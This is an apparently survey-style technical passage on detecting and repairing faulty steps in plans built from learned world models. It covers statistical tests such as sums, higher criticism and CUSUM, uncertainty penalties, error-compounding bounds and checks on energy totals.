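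Checking a step takes more trials when its predicted chance of success is low. For example, the model gives the push at the door a probability of 0.05 of working. If that figure is right, n pushes all fail with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n exceeds log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so it takes 59 failures in a row. The table gives the number of failures needed for other probabilities.

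| Predicted chance of success | Failures for 95% confidence | Failures for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |

For 95% confidence, the number of attempts needed is roughly 3 divided by the predicted probability of success. The test can end early, because a single success proves that the door isn't locked. The engineer will need 19 pushes on average if the door is stiff and all 59 if it is locked.

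Even 59 failures don't prove that the probability is zero. The chance that the door is locked after those failures also depends on how likely a locked door was to begin with. If locked and stiff doors were equally likely, that chance rises to about 95%. If only one door in ten was locked, it rises to about 70%.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and alike. Pushing the same door 59 times from the same angle may produce the same failure 59 times. Some actions are also too dangerous to try even once, such as driving a robot toward a ledge that the model may have missed.

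An agent can also compare prediction and reality automatically as it acts. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, a paper published at a conference in 2025, developed a version that needs no hand-set threshold. After each real step, the world model estimates the current latent state from its memory and the new image together. The method measures how far this estimate is from one based on memory alone, which is the model's prediction. It raises an alarm if that distance exceeds

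D(neither) − D(image alone),

where D is the distance from the full estimate to an estimate made with only the information in brackets. The limit is therefore how much the image alone improves on having no information. Normally memory predicts the new state well and the distance stays below this limit. When the world changes unexpectedly, the distance grows and the limit tends to shrink.

Zollicoffer and colleagues designed the method to detect lasting changes to an environment, such as cars becoming invisible in Freeway. It could also identify the first step where a plan's execution departs from the prediction. The agent has already taken that step by then, so detection can only stop the agent from continuing the plan.

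### Model uncertainty against sensors and past collisions

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, compared outside evidence with a model's own uncertainty. A simulated robot drove through a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it sensed with lidar, a device that measures distances with laser beams. At each decision the planner compared 50 action sequences of 10 steps. Their cost was the predicted distance to the goal plus a weighted risk term. Wang tried four such terms:

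- The model's uncertainty about its predictions.
- How close the planned path came to obstacles that the robot could currently see.
- How soon the path came within 0.4 metres of an obstacle.
- The output of a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps to predict collisions.

The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision. The last column gives each signal's AUROC for detecting collisions.

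| Risk term | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | – |
| Closeness to obstacles | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

The rise from 26% to 34% is less than two standard errors if the episodes are independent, so chance could explain it. But the uncertainty penalty clearly failed to make the robot safer, and the drop to 1% is far too large for chance to explain.

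According to Wang, the model was most uncertain in open areas with little data. Its uncertainty was low beside moving obstacles because it could predict them well once the robot had seen them. Over about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative. A planner that avoids uncertainty may therefore steer the robot out of open space and into a narrow gap.

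*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) found a similar weakness in a world model used in CARLA, a driving simulator. The model represented obstacles in states based on real observations but tended to lose them in imagined states. The planner's ensemble uncertainty did not reveal the loss, and its AUROC for detecting obstacles was 0.52, about chance.

Uncertainty may still help find faulty transitions despite both results. Wang measured whether it predicts collisions, and a model can predict a collision correctly and with confidence. The closeness term also had an advantage because a collision is by definition an event at zero distance, so the term is in effect the wall rule with a safety margin. Collision rates don't show how often the robot reached its goal, and Wang warns that too large a penalty can prevent it from doing so. The penalty may work better where the agent observes everything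 and outcomes change smoothly. Wang advises measuring how well a signal predicts the outcome of interest before adding it to a planner.

### Repairing the plan and searching again

Once the engineer has confirmed a fault, the simplest response is to cut the plan just before the faulty step and replan from there. This is safe if the earlier steps are correct, but those steps may no longer be worth taking. In the wall example, an agent that takes the first two steps and then replans needs 2 + 14 = 16 steps and earns 4, while one that replans from the start earns 8. The engineer should keep the early steps only if the agent has already taken them.

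A second option is to penalise the step and repeat the search. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL, which cuts rollouts off at unknown steps, with MOPO, which subtracts a penalty that grows with uncertainty. With a penalty, the planner can still cross a doubtful step if the expected gain is large enough. The plan through the wall has a predicted return of 15 and the route through the door returns 8, so the planner will choose the door only if the penalty is more than 7.

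The third option is to collect data at the fault and retrain the model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a cycle of running the planner in the real environment, adding its failures to the training data, fine-tuning the world model and retraining the planner. The failures come from places where the planner exploits the model, and ordinary recordings may not cover those places.

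More data of this kind doesn't always help. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a world model. The first runs a gradient-based planner's action sequences in a simulator, adds the true outcomes to the training data and fine-tunes the model. The second, adversarial training, makes small changes to recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error.

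| Task | Original model | Trained on the planner's own rollouts | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% |

Training on the planner's rollouts raised success on only one task and did not reduce the gap between predicted and simulated results. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data may not be the main cause. Adversarial training made the predicted cost change more smoothly with the actions, which left the planner fewer false optima. The planner's rollouts came from whole plans, though, so the experiment doesn't test whether training on data collected around one confirmed fault would help. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, retraining helped with the Wall failures only after the mislabelled recordings that caused them were corrected.

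After any repair, the next search again selects the plan with the highest predicted return, which may contain another fault close to the first. Suppose the engineer forbids only the exact step through the wall, and each place farther along the wall adds two steps to the route. Crossing one place to the left or right then has a predicted return of 13, two places 11 and three places 9, all higher than the 8 for the door. Counting the original route, the planner could propose seven routes through the wall before it chose the door. Adding the whole wall to the map, or retraining on attempts at several places along it, could remove all seven at once.

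## When the false gain is spread over many steps

The repairs so far rely on one step standing out. A plan's false gain can also come from many errors, each too small to fail a check. Adding a check may make such plans more common, because the next search selects plans whose errors pass the check.

### How a penalty shapes the errors

Let the sensitivity gₜ be the increase in predicted return per unit of model error at step t. If the errors eₜ are small, the false gain is about Σ gₜeₜ. A planner that subtracts a penalty for suspected errors searches for the errors that give the largest gain minus the penalty.

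With a quadratic penalty of ½λeₜ² per step, the planner's objective is highest when the error at each step is gₜ/λ. Every step with any sensitivity then contains some error, because the penalty on a small enough error is less than the predicted return it adds. With a cap that rejects errors above c and ignores smaller ones, the planner's objective is highest when every error is raised to c. With a linear penalty of λ|eₜ|, an error raises the objective only where gₜ is greater than λ, so the false gain can come entirely from the most sensitive step.

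The table shows results for a 50-step plan in which one step has a sensitivity of 2 and the other 49 have a sensitivity of 1.

| Penalty | Error at an ordinary step | Error at the sensitive step | Sensitive step's share of the false gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1/λ | 2/λ | 7.5% |
| Cap at c | c | c | 3.9% |
| Linear, with λ = 1.5 | 0 | As large as the model allows | 100% |

Published methods use all three kinds of penalty. MOReL's limit on ensemble disagreement is a cap, the round-trip check averages squared residuals, and SAGE subtracts a linear penalty, the average of unsquared distances. Their planners can only exploit errors by finding actions for which the model makes them, and SAGE only chooses among 50 finished plans. The table therefore shows what each penalty favours, not what a given search will find. An engineer who expects to look for the fault afterwards still has a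 reason to prefer a linear penalty, because it tends to leave the error in one place.

Caps can miss errors that are small at each step but add up over many steps. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) derives a limit on how far the planned and real paths can drift apart if the model is within its tolerance at every step. Drift beyond that limit proves that at least one step exceeded the tolerance, but a smaller drift can occur even when no step did. If errors simply add up, 50 errors of 1 millimetre can move a robot 5 centimetres off course.

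One response is to limit the total as well, as Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) do in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* for the imagined rollouts that agents train on. Their method, Infoprop, uses an ensemble to estimate how much uncertainty about the real next state remains after the model's prediction. It stops a rollout if this uncertainty is too large at any one step or when summed along the rollout. They report much longer usable rollouts and better training data. But the method assumes that the model's average error is negligible, so it would miss a small overestimate that all members of the ensemble share.

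### One big error or many small ones

Without a penalty, the pattern depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Because of the optimizer's curse, the plan that wins a search tends to have an unusually large total error. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* (Nair, Wierman and Zwart, 2022) describes two ways in which a sum of independent, non-negative quantities can become unusually large.

Under the catastrophe principle, when a sum is very large, one quantity accounts for almost all of it. Formally, the probability that the largest quantity exceeds t, divided by the probability that the sum exceeds t, approaches 1 as t grows. Most common heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are rare but not extremely rare, behave this way. For example, earthquakes killed about 320,600 people worldwide in 2010, about 316,000 of them in a single earthquake in Haiti.

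Under the conspiracy principle, the same ratio approaches 0 because many moderately large values make up the sum. Common light-tailed distributions, such as the normal distribution, follow this principle.

Nair and colleagues illustrate the difference with two quantities that each average 1 but happen to add up to 10. If they come from a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution with shape 0.5, one of them supplies at least 90% of the total about two times in three. If they come from a light-tailed one with shape 2, each supplies 40% to 60% of the total about 93% of the time.

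Suppose a planner chooses among 300 plans with equal true returns. Each has 50 steps, and each step adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to the predicted return. The plan with the highest predicted return typically has a total error of about 20. Given that total, each step's error has a mean of only 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.99, compared with 0 and 1 in an ordinary plan, so no step looks unusual even though the plan's false gain is large.

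A model that is accurate nearly everywhere but leaves out a wall is closer to the heavy-tailed case. A model that slightly underestimates friction will produce many small errors, which are not independent because they have the same cause. The two principles also apply only to totals that are extreme for the number of steps. A moderate total can come from many small errors even if their distribution has a heavy tail.

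### Fifty small errors

Suppose an engineer uses a second model to estimate the false gain at each step of a 50-step plan. One noise unit is the standard deviation of these estimates on ordinary steps. In this plan, every step has a false gain of 0.4 noise units on average, for a total of 20 units.

An alarm that sounds when any step exceeds 3 units will sound for 21% of such plans and 6.5% of plans without the shift, so it provides little evidence of whether a plan has the shift.

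Summing the 50 estimates works much better. If the noise is independent from step to step, the sum has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1 units, so a total of 20 units is 2.8 standard deviations above zero. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags a plan when the sum exceeds 1.645 × 7.1 = 11.6 units, and it detects 88% of the shifted plans.

The table compares the two tests when both have a false-alarm rate of 5%, which means raising the single-step alarm to 3.08 units.

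| Errors in the plan | Detected by the single-step alarm | Detected by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 units at each of 50 steps | 17% | 88% |
| 5 units at one step | 97% | 17% |

An engineer who doesn't know which pattern to expect needs both tests, each with a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

The sum does not identify a faulty step, and no single step in this plan accounts for the false gain. Even a perfect simulator, which would remove the noise, would show only that each step contributes 2% of that gain.

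The engineer has to add up the estimated false gains rather than the jumps themselves, because a plan that really is better also has a larger sum of jumps.

The test is also sensitive to correlated noise. If the noise in every pair of steps had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum would be 17.2 units instead of 7.1, and the 5% test would give false alarms for 25% of ordinary plans. Setting the threshold from the sums of whole confirmed plans would bring that rate back to 5%, but the test would then detect only 32% of the shifted plans.

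*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) tracks a world model's errors in predicting states and rewards while a robot operates, and raises an alarm when either error is more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean. This suits sudden changes, such as damage to the robot, but a small, lasting shift would gradually become part of the rolling mean.

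### Detecting errors without locating them

Even if only some steps are faulty, an engineer may be able to detect that a plan contains errors without being able to tell which steps are wrong. Suppose 25 of the 50 steps are 0.8 units too high and the other 25 are correct. The total error is again 20 units, and the test on the sum again detects 88% of such plans. The best rule for labeling individual steps calls a step faulty if its estimate exceeds 0.4, halfway between the averages for correct and faulty steps. This rule mislabels 34% of the steps, or about 17 of the 50.

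Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study this problem for large numbers of independent scores. Of n scores with standard normal noise, about n^(1−β) have a mean of √(2r log n) and the rest have a mean of zero. A larger β makes the faults rarer, and a larger r makes them stronger. As n grows, some test can detect the faults almost without error if

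- r > β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1.

Below this boundary, every test becomes useless. Finding the individual faults requires a stronger signal, roughly r > β. About n^(1−q) of the correct scores will exceed a threshold of √(2q log n) by chance. The faults above the threshold outnumber these only if q > β, and most of the faults exceed it only if r > q. With β = 0.6, detecting that faults exist needs r above 0.1, but locating them needs r above 0.6.

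Their test, higher criticism, builds on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In his story, a young researcher runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's score compares the two numbers:

√n · (fraction significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

A score of 2 or more suggests that some of the effects are real. Tukey set the significance level α at 5%, and Donoho and Jin take the highest score over a range of levels.

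In a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2014) simulated a million scores, of which 1,000 had a mean of 2. Higher criticism clearly distinguished these data from pure noise. But about 32 correct scores and 23 faulty ones would exceed 4, so more than half of the scores above 4 would be false alarms. The other 977 faulty scores would be mixed in with the ordinary ones.

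The theory also implies that, for large n, checking the largest score is as good as any test if there are fewer than about n^(1/4) faults, and that the sum works well if there are more than about √n. Higher criticism covers the range in between. For 50 steps these limits are about 3 and 7 faults, but with so few steps they are only a rough guide. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) notes that higher criticism is also optimal in the limit when faults are common. In the example with 50 small errors, though, an average of 5.3 steps would be significant at the 5% level, compared with 2.5 if there were no errors. Tukey's score would be only about 1.8, so the sum is the better choice there.

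### Adding up the evidence in order

Neither the sum nor higher criticism uses the order of the steps. If the errors begin when a plan enters an area that the model knows badly, the earlier steps add only noise to the sum. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, can discard them. It starts at S₀ = 0 and updates

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ),

where Zᵢ is the logarithm of how much more probable the score at step i is with the shift than without it. The test sounds an alarm when Sᵢ reaches a chosen threshold. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the test to the reasoning steps of language models, points out that this is the same as adding up the evidence from every possible starting point and keeping the largest total.

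For a shift of 0.4 noise units, a score of x gives Zᵢ = 0.4x − 0.08. An ordinary step lowers the sum by 0.08 on average, and a shifted step raises it by 0.08. If the errors begin at step 21 of a 50-step plan, the last 30 steps add about 2.4, which makes the shift about 11 times as probable as no shift. The last step at which the sum was zero gives a rough estimate of where the errors began. The noise in each step's contribution is 0.4, five times the average change, so the engineer can narrow the fault to a stretch of the plan but not to a single step.

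*Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) notes that CUSUM is the best possible test for a change if the distributions before and after the change are known exactly. An engineer seldom knows the size of the shift, so has to choose the smallest one worth detecting. A single threshold also may not suit every situation. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies CUSUM to the errors of a model that predicts vehicles' paths. CUSUM with a separate threshold for each mode of operation detected changes sooner than CUSUM with one threshold, with the same or a lower false alarm rate.

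*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives a similar reason for pooling evidence while a system is running. Monitors that estimate each state's transition probabilities separately need many visits to every state before they can show that a model is wrong. A single score that combines the discrepancies from all states may need less data, provided it consistently reflects the model's error.

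### Simulated creatures that swam on calculation errors

An early case of a false gain spread over many steps comes from simulated evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. When he selected them for swimming, some moved through the water at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. His simulator used Euler's method, which advances the physics in short, straight steps. This worked well for normal movements, but in fast ones the errors accumulated and gave the creatures energy that had no physical source.

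The simplest form of Euler's method can spread a false gain in energy over many steps. For a part that oscillates like a weight on a spring, each time step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is the angular frequency in radians per second and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy rises by 0.01% per step and by 0.5% over 50 steps. A part that oscillates ten times as fast gains 1% per step and 64% over 50 steps. An energy test with a tolerance of 2% per step would pass each of these steps.

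When Sims selected creatures for jumping, they exploited a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way. That false gain came from a single event, so checking individual steps could have found it. In both cases the search exploited whatever error the simulator had, even though the simulator was written by people rather than learned.

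### How small errors grow with the horizon

The longer a plan is, the less noticeable its individual errors need to be. In a version of the simulation lemma for plans of H steps without discounting, let the rewards be exact and lie between 0 and 1, and let the next-state probabilities differ by at most ε in total at each step. Lobel and Parr give the usual bound on the return error, εH(H − 1)/4, and their own tight bound,

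H − (2/ε)(1 − (1 − ε/2)ᴴ).

The usual bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong and more rewards after each step. The table uses ε = 0.002, so the model misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step.

| Steps | Usual bound | Tight bound | Tight bound as a share of the highest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.4% |
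| 100 | 4.95 | 4.79 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 367.7 | 37% |

In the 100-step plan, the error at the first step matters most because it can affect 99 later rewards, but it accounts for only about 2% of the total. In their survey, Luo and colleagues give quadratic growth as the reason some methods limit imagined rollouts to fewer than 10 steps.

The growth is slower if rewards can't accumulate. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers tasks in which the total return is between 0 and 1, such as reaching a goal. Errors in the simulated states then change the predicted value by at most the smaller of Hε and 1, where ε is now the misplaced probability per step. If 0.1% of the probability is misplaced at each of 100 steps, the change is at most 10% of the highest possible return.

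How the environment responds to a small deviation also matters. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* bounds the state error after k steps by ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1), where ε is the error made at each step and L is the most that a step can multiply an existing error by. After 50 steps, the bound is about 10ε for L = 0.9, 50ε as L approaches 1, and 1,164ε for L = 1.1. When L = 1.1, an error at the first step can grow 107-fold by the end, so a planner gains most from errors at the start of the plan.

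Such bounds can greatly exaggerate how fast the error grows. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* tested seven kinds of network whose estimated amplification factors ranged from 8.7 to 224.9 per step. The median error barely changed between 4 and 32 steps, although 5 of the 21 runs diverged.

When the return gap is large but the prediction error is small at every step, the false gain may still come from a single step. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that some of what researchers call compounding may come from the one-step errors themselves. Most learned models minimise the distance between predicted and real states, but the theory requires accurate probabilities. A model can be close in distance and still predict states that the environment never produces. Jiang shows that a small distance guarantees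 a small error in value if the value function is smooth. It isn't smooth at the missing wall, where an error of one position changes the value by 20. An engineer should therefore compare the steps by their errors in value before ruling out a single faulty step.

### Testing blocks of steps

If the errors lie in one part of the plan, an engineer can look for them by testing blocks of steps. Suppose ten consecutive steps out of 50 are each 1 noise unit too high. With an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the single-step alarm detects about 20% of such plans, and a test on the sum of all 50 steps detects about 41%. Dividing the plan into five blocks of ten and testing the sum of each detects about 81% if the faulty steps fill one block exactly. If half of them fall in one block and half in the next, the rate drops to about 42%. Overlapping blocks or a CUSUM test reduce this problem.

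If a simulator is available, the engineer can replace a whole block of imagined transitions with real ones. The repeated halving described earlier relies on a few steps causing the gap, so it saves little work when every block contains errors. Choosing blocks only around the steps that seem important can also miss errors elsewhere. In *Events, Not Pixels*, most of DIAMOND's return error on Boxing appeared to lie outside the real scoring events.

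Grouping steps into blocks doesn't help if the errors run through the whole plan. In the example with an error of 0.4 units at every step, the errors in each block of ten steps add up to 4 units and the noise level is 3.2, so no block stands out.

### Checking totals over the whole plan

Some physical rules are more useful when applied to a whole plan than to a single step. The swinging part that gains 1% of its energy per step passes a test with a 2% tolerance at each of 50 steps, but comparing its energy at the start and the end shows a gain of 64%.

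For a robot, the engineer can compare the rise in energy over the plan with the work done by the motors. Similar checks apply to the total distance travelled, the fuel used or the number of objects in the scene. The tolerance for the whole plan should be much smaller than the sum of the tolerances for its steps. If each of 50 steps allows three standard deviations of independent measurement noise, the limits add up to 150 times the standard deviation for one step, but three standard deviations of the summed noise is only about 21 times that value. Comparing only the first and last states can allow an even smaller tolerance, because the measurement errors in between don't affect the result.

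These checks detect only errors that change the total. For example, if a robot should lose 30 joules to friction but the model also adds 30 joules by mistake, the robot's energy appears constant and the plan passes. The engineer would need a separate estimate of the friction to notice the error. A failed check shows that the plan is impossible, but not which steps are responsible.

### Looking for a shared cause

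An error spread over many steps may still have a single source in the model. If a model's friction coefficient is too low, every predicted slide goes slightly too far, and correcting that one number fixes all the steps. The failures on Wall also had a single source, mislabelled data that halved the predicted effect of every action.

To find a shared cause, the engineer can test whether the errors follow some property of the steps, such as the size of the action, the robot's speed or the length of the time step. If the error at step t is b times a property fₜ plus noise, the best estimate of b is

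b̂ = Σ fₜeₜ / Σ fₜ²,

and its standard error is 1/√(Σ fₜ²) noise units. With fₜ = 1 at every step, this is the test on the sum again, and b̂ is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.14. If fₜ varies, the estimate also shows whether the errors grow with that property. In the friction example, steps in which nothing slides should have no error.

A shared cause also recurs in other plans, so the engineer can combine them. With ten plans of 50 steps, the standard error falls to 0.045, and a shift of 0.4 is about nine standard errors from zero. Combining plans is probably the most effective remedy for an error in every step, because the evidence accumulates and leads to a repair. It would be much less useful for a single missing wall, which affects only the plans that cross it.

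Several causes can fit the same errors. If the model always predicts that a pushed block will slide too far, it may have the wrong friction, the wrong mass or the wrong scale for the robot's force. The engineer can distinguish these causes with trials in which they would produce different errors. For instance, a lighter block needs less force to reach a given speed, but after the robot lets go, it slides just as far as a heavier one with the same speed and friction. The engineer can then correct the suspected parameter and predict the same plan's return again to see how much of the false gain it explains.

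### Few tests on optimised plans

Few experiments have directly tested plans that evade step-by-step checks. The arguments about penalties and tails predict when a search should spread its errors over many steps, but no study discussed here optimised plans against such a check and then measured how the false gain was divided among the steps.

*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) provides indirect evidence from the block-pushing task PushT. It compares 700 ordinary sequences of 32 transitions with 5,250 altered ones, using only the pusher's positions and the goals. A score based on the root-mean-square error over the whole sequence had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.957 for the maximum of several different warning signals. Pooling the errors therefore worked at least as well as looking for the most extreme signal. But the alterations were artificial, and a planner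 would have searched for errors that keep the score low.

The closest result from a real search is the round-trip check on Wall, where the success rate fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when the planner searched for twice as long. That search penalised the average squared residual, which should favour many small errors over one large one. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* reports how many plans succeeded but not how the errors were divided among the blocks, so a few large errors that the check missed could also have caused the fall. Replacing the blocks of the failed plans one at a time with real transitions would distinguish the two explanations.
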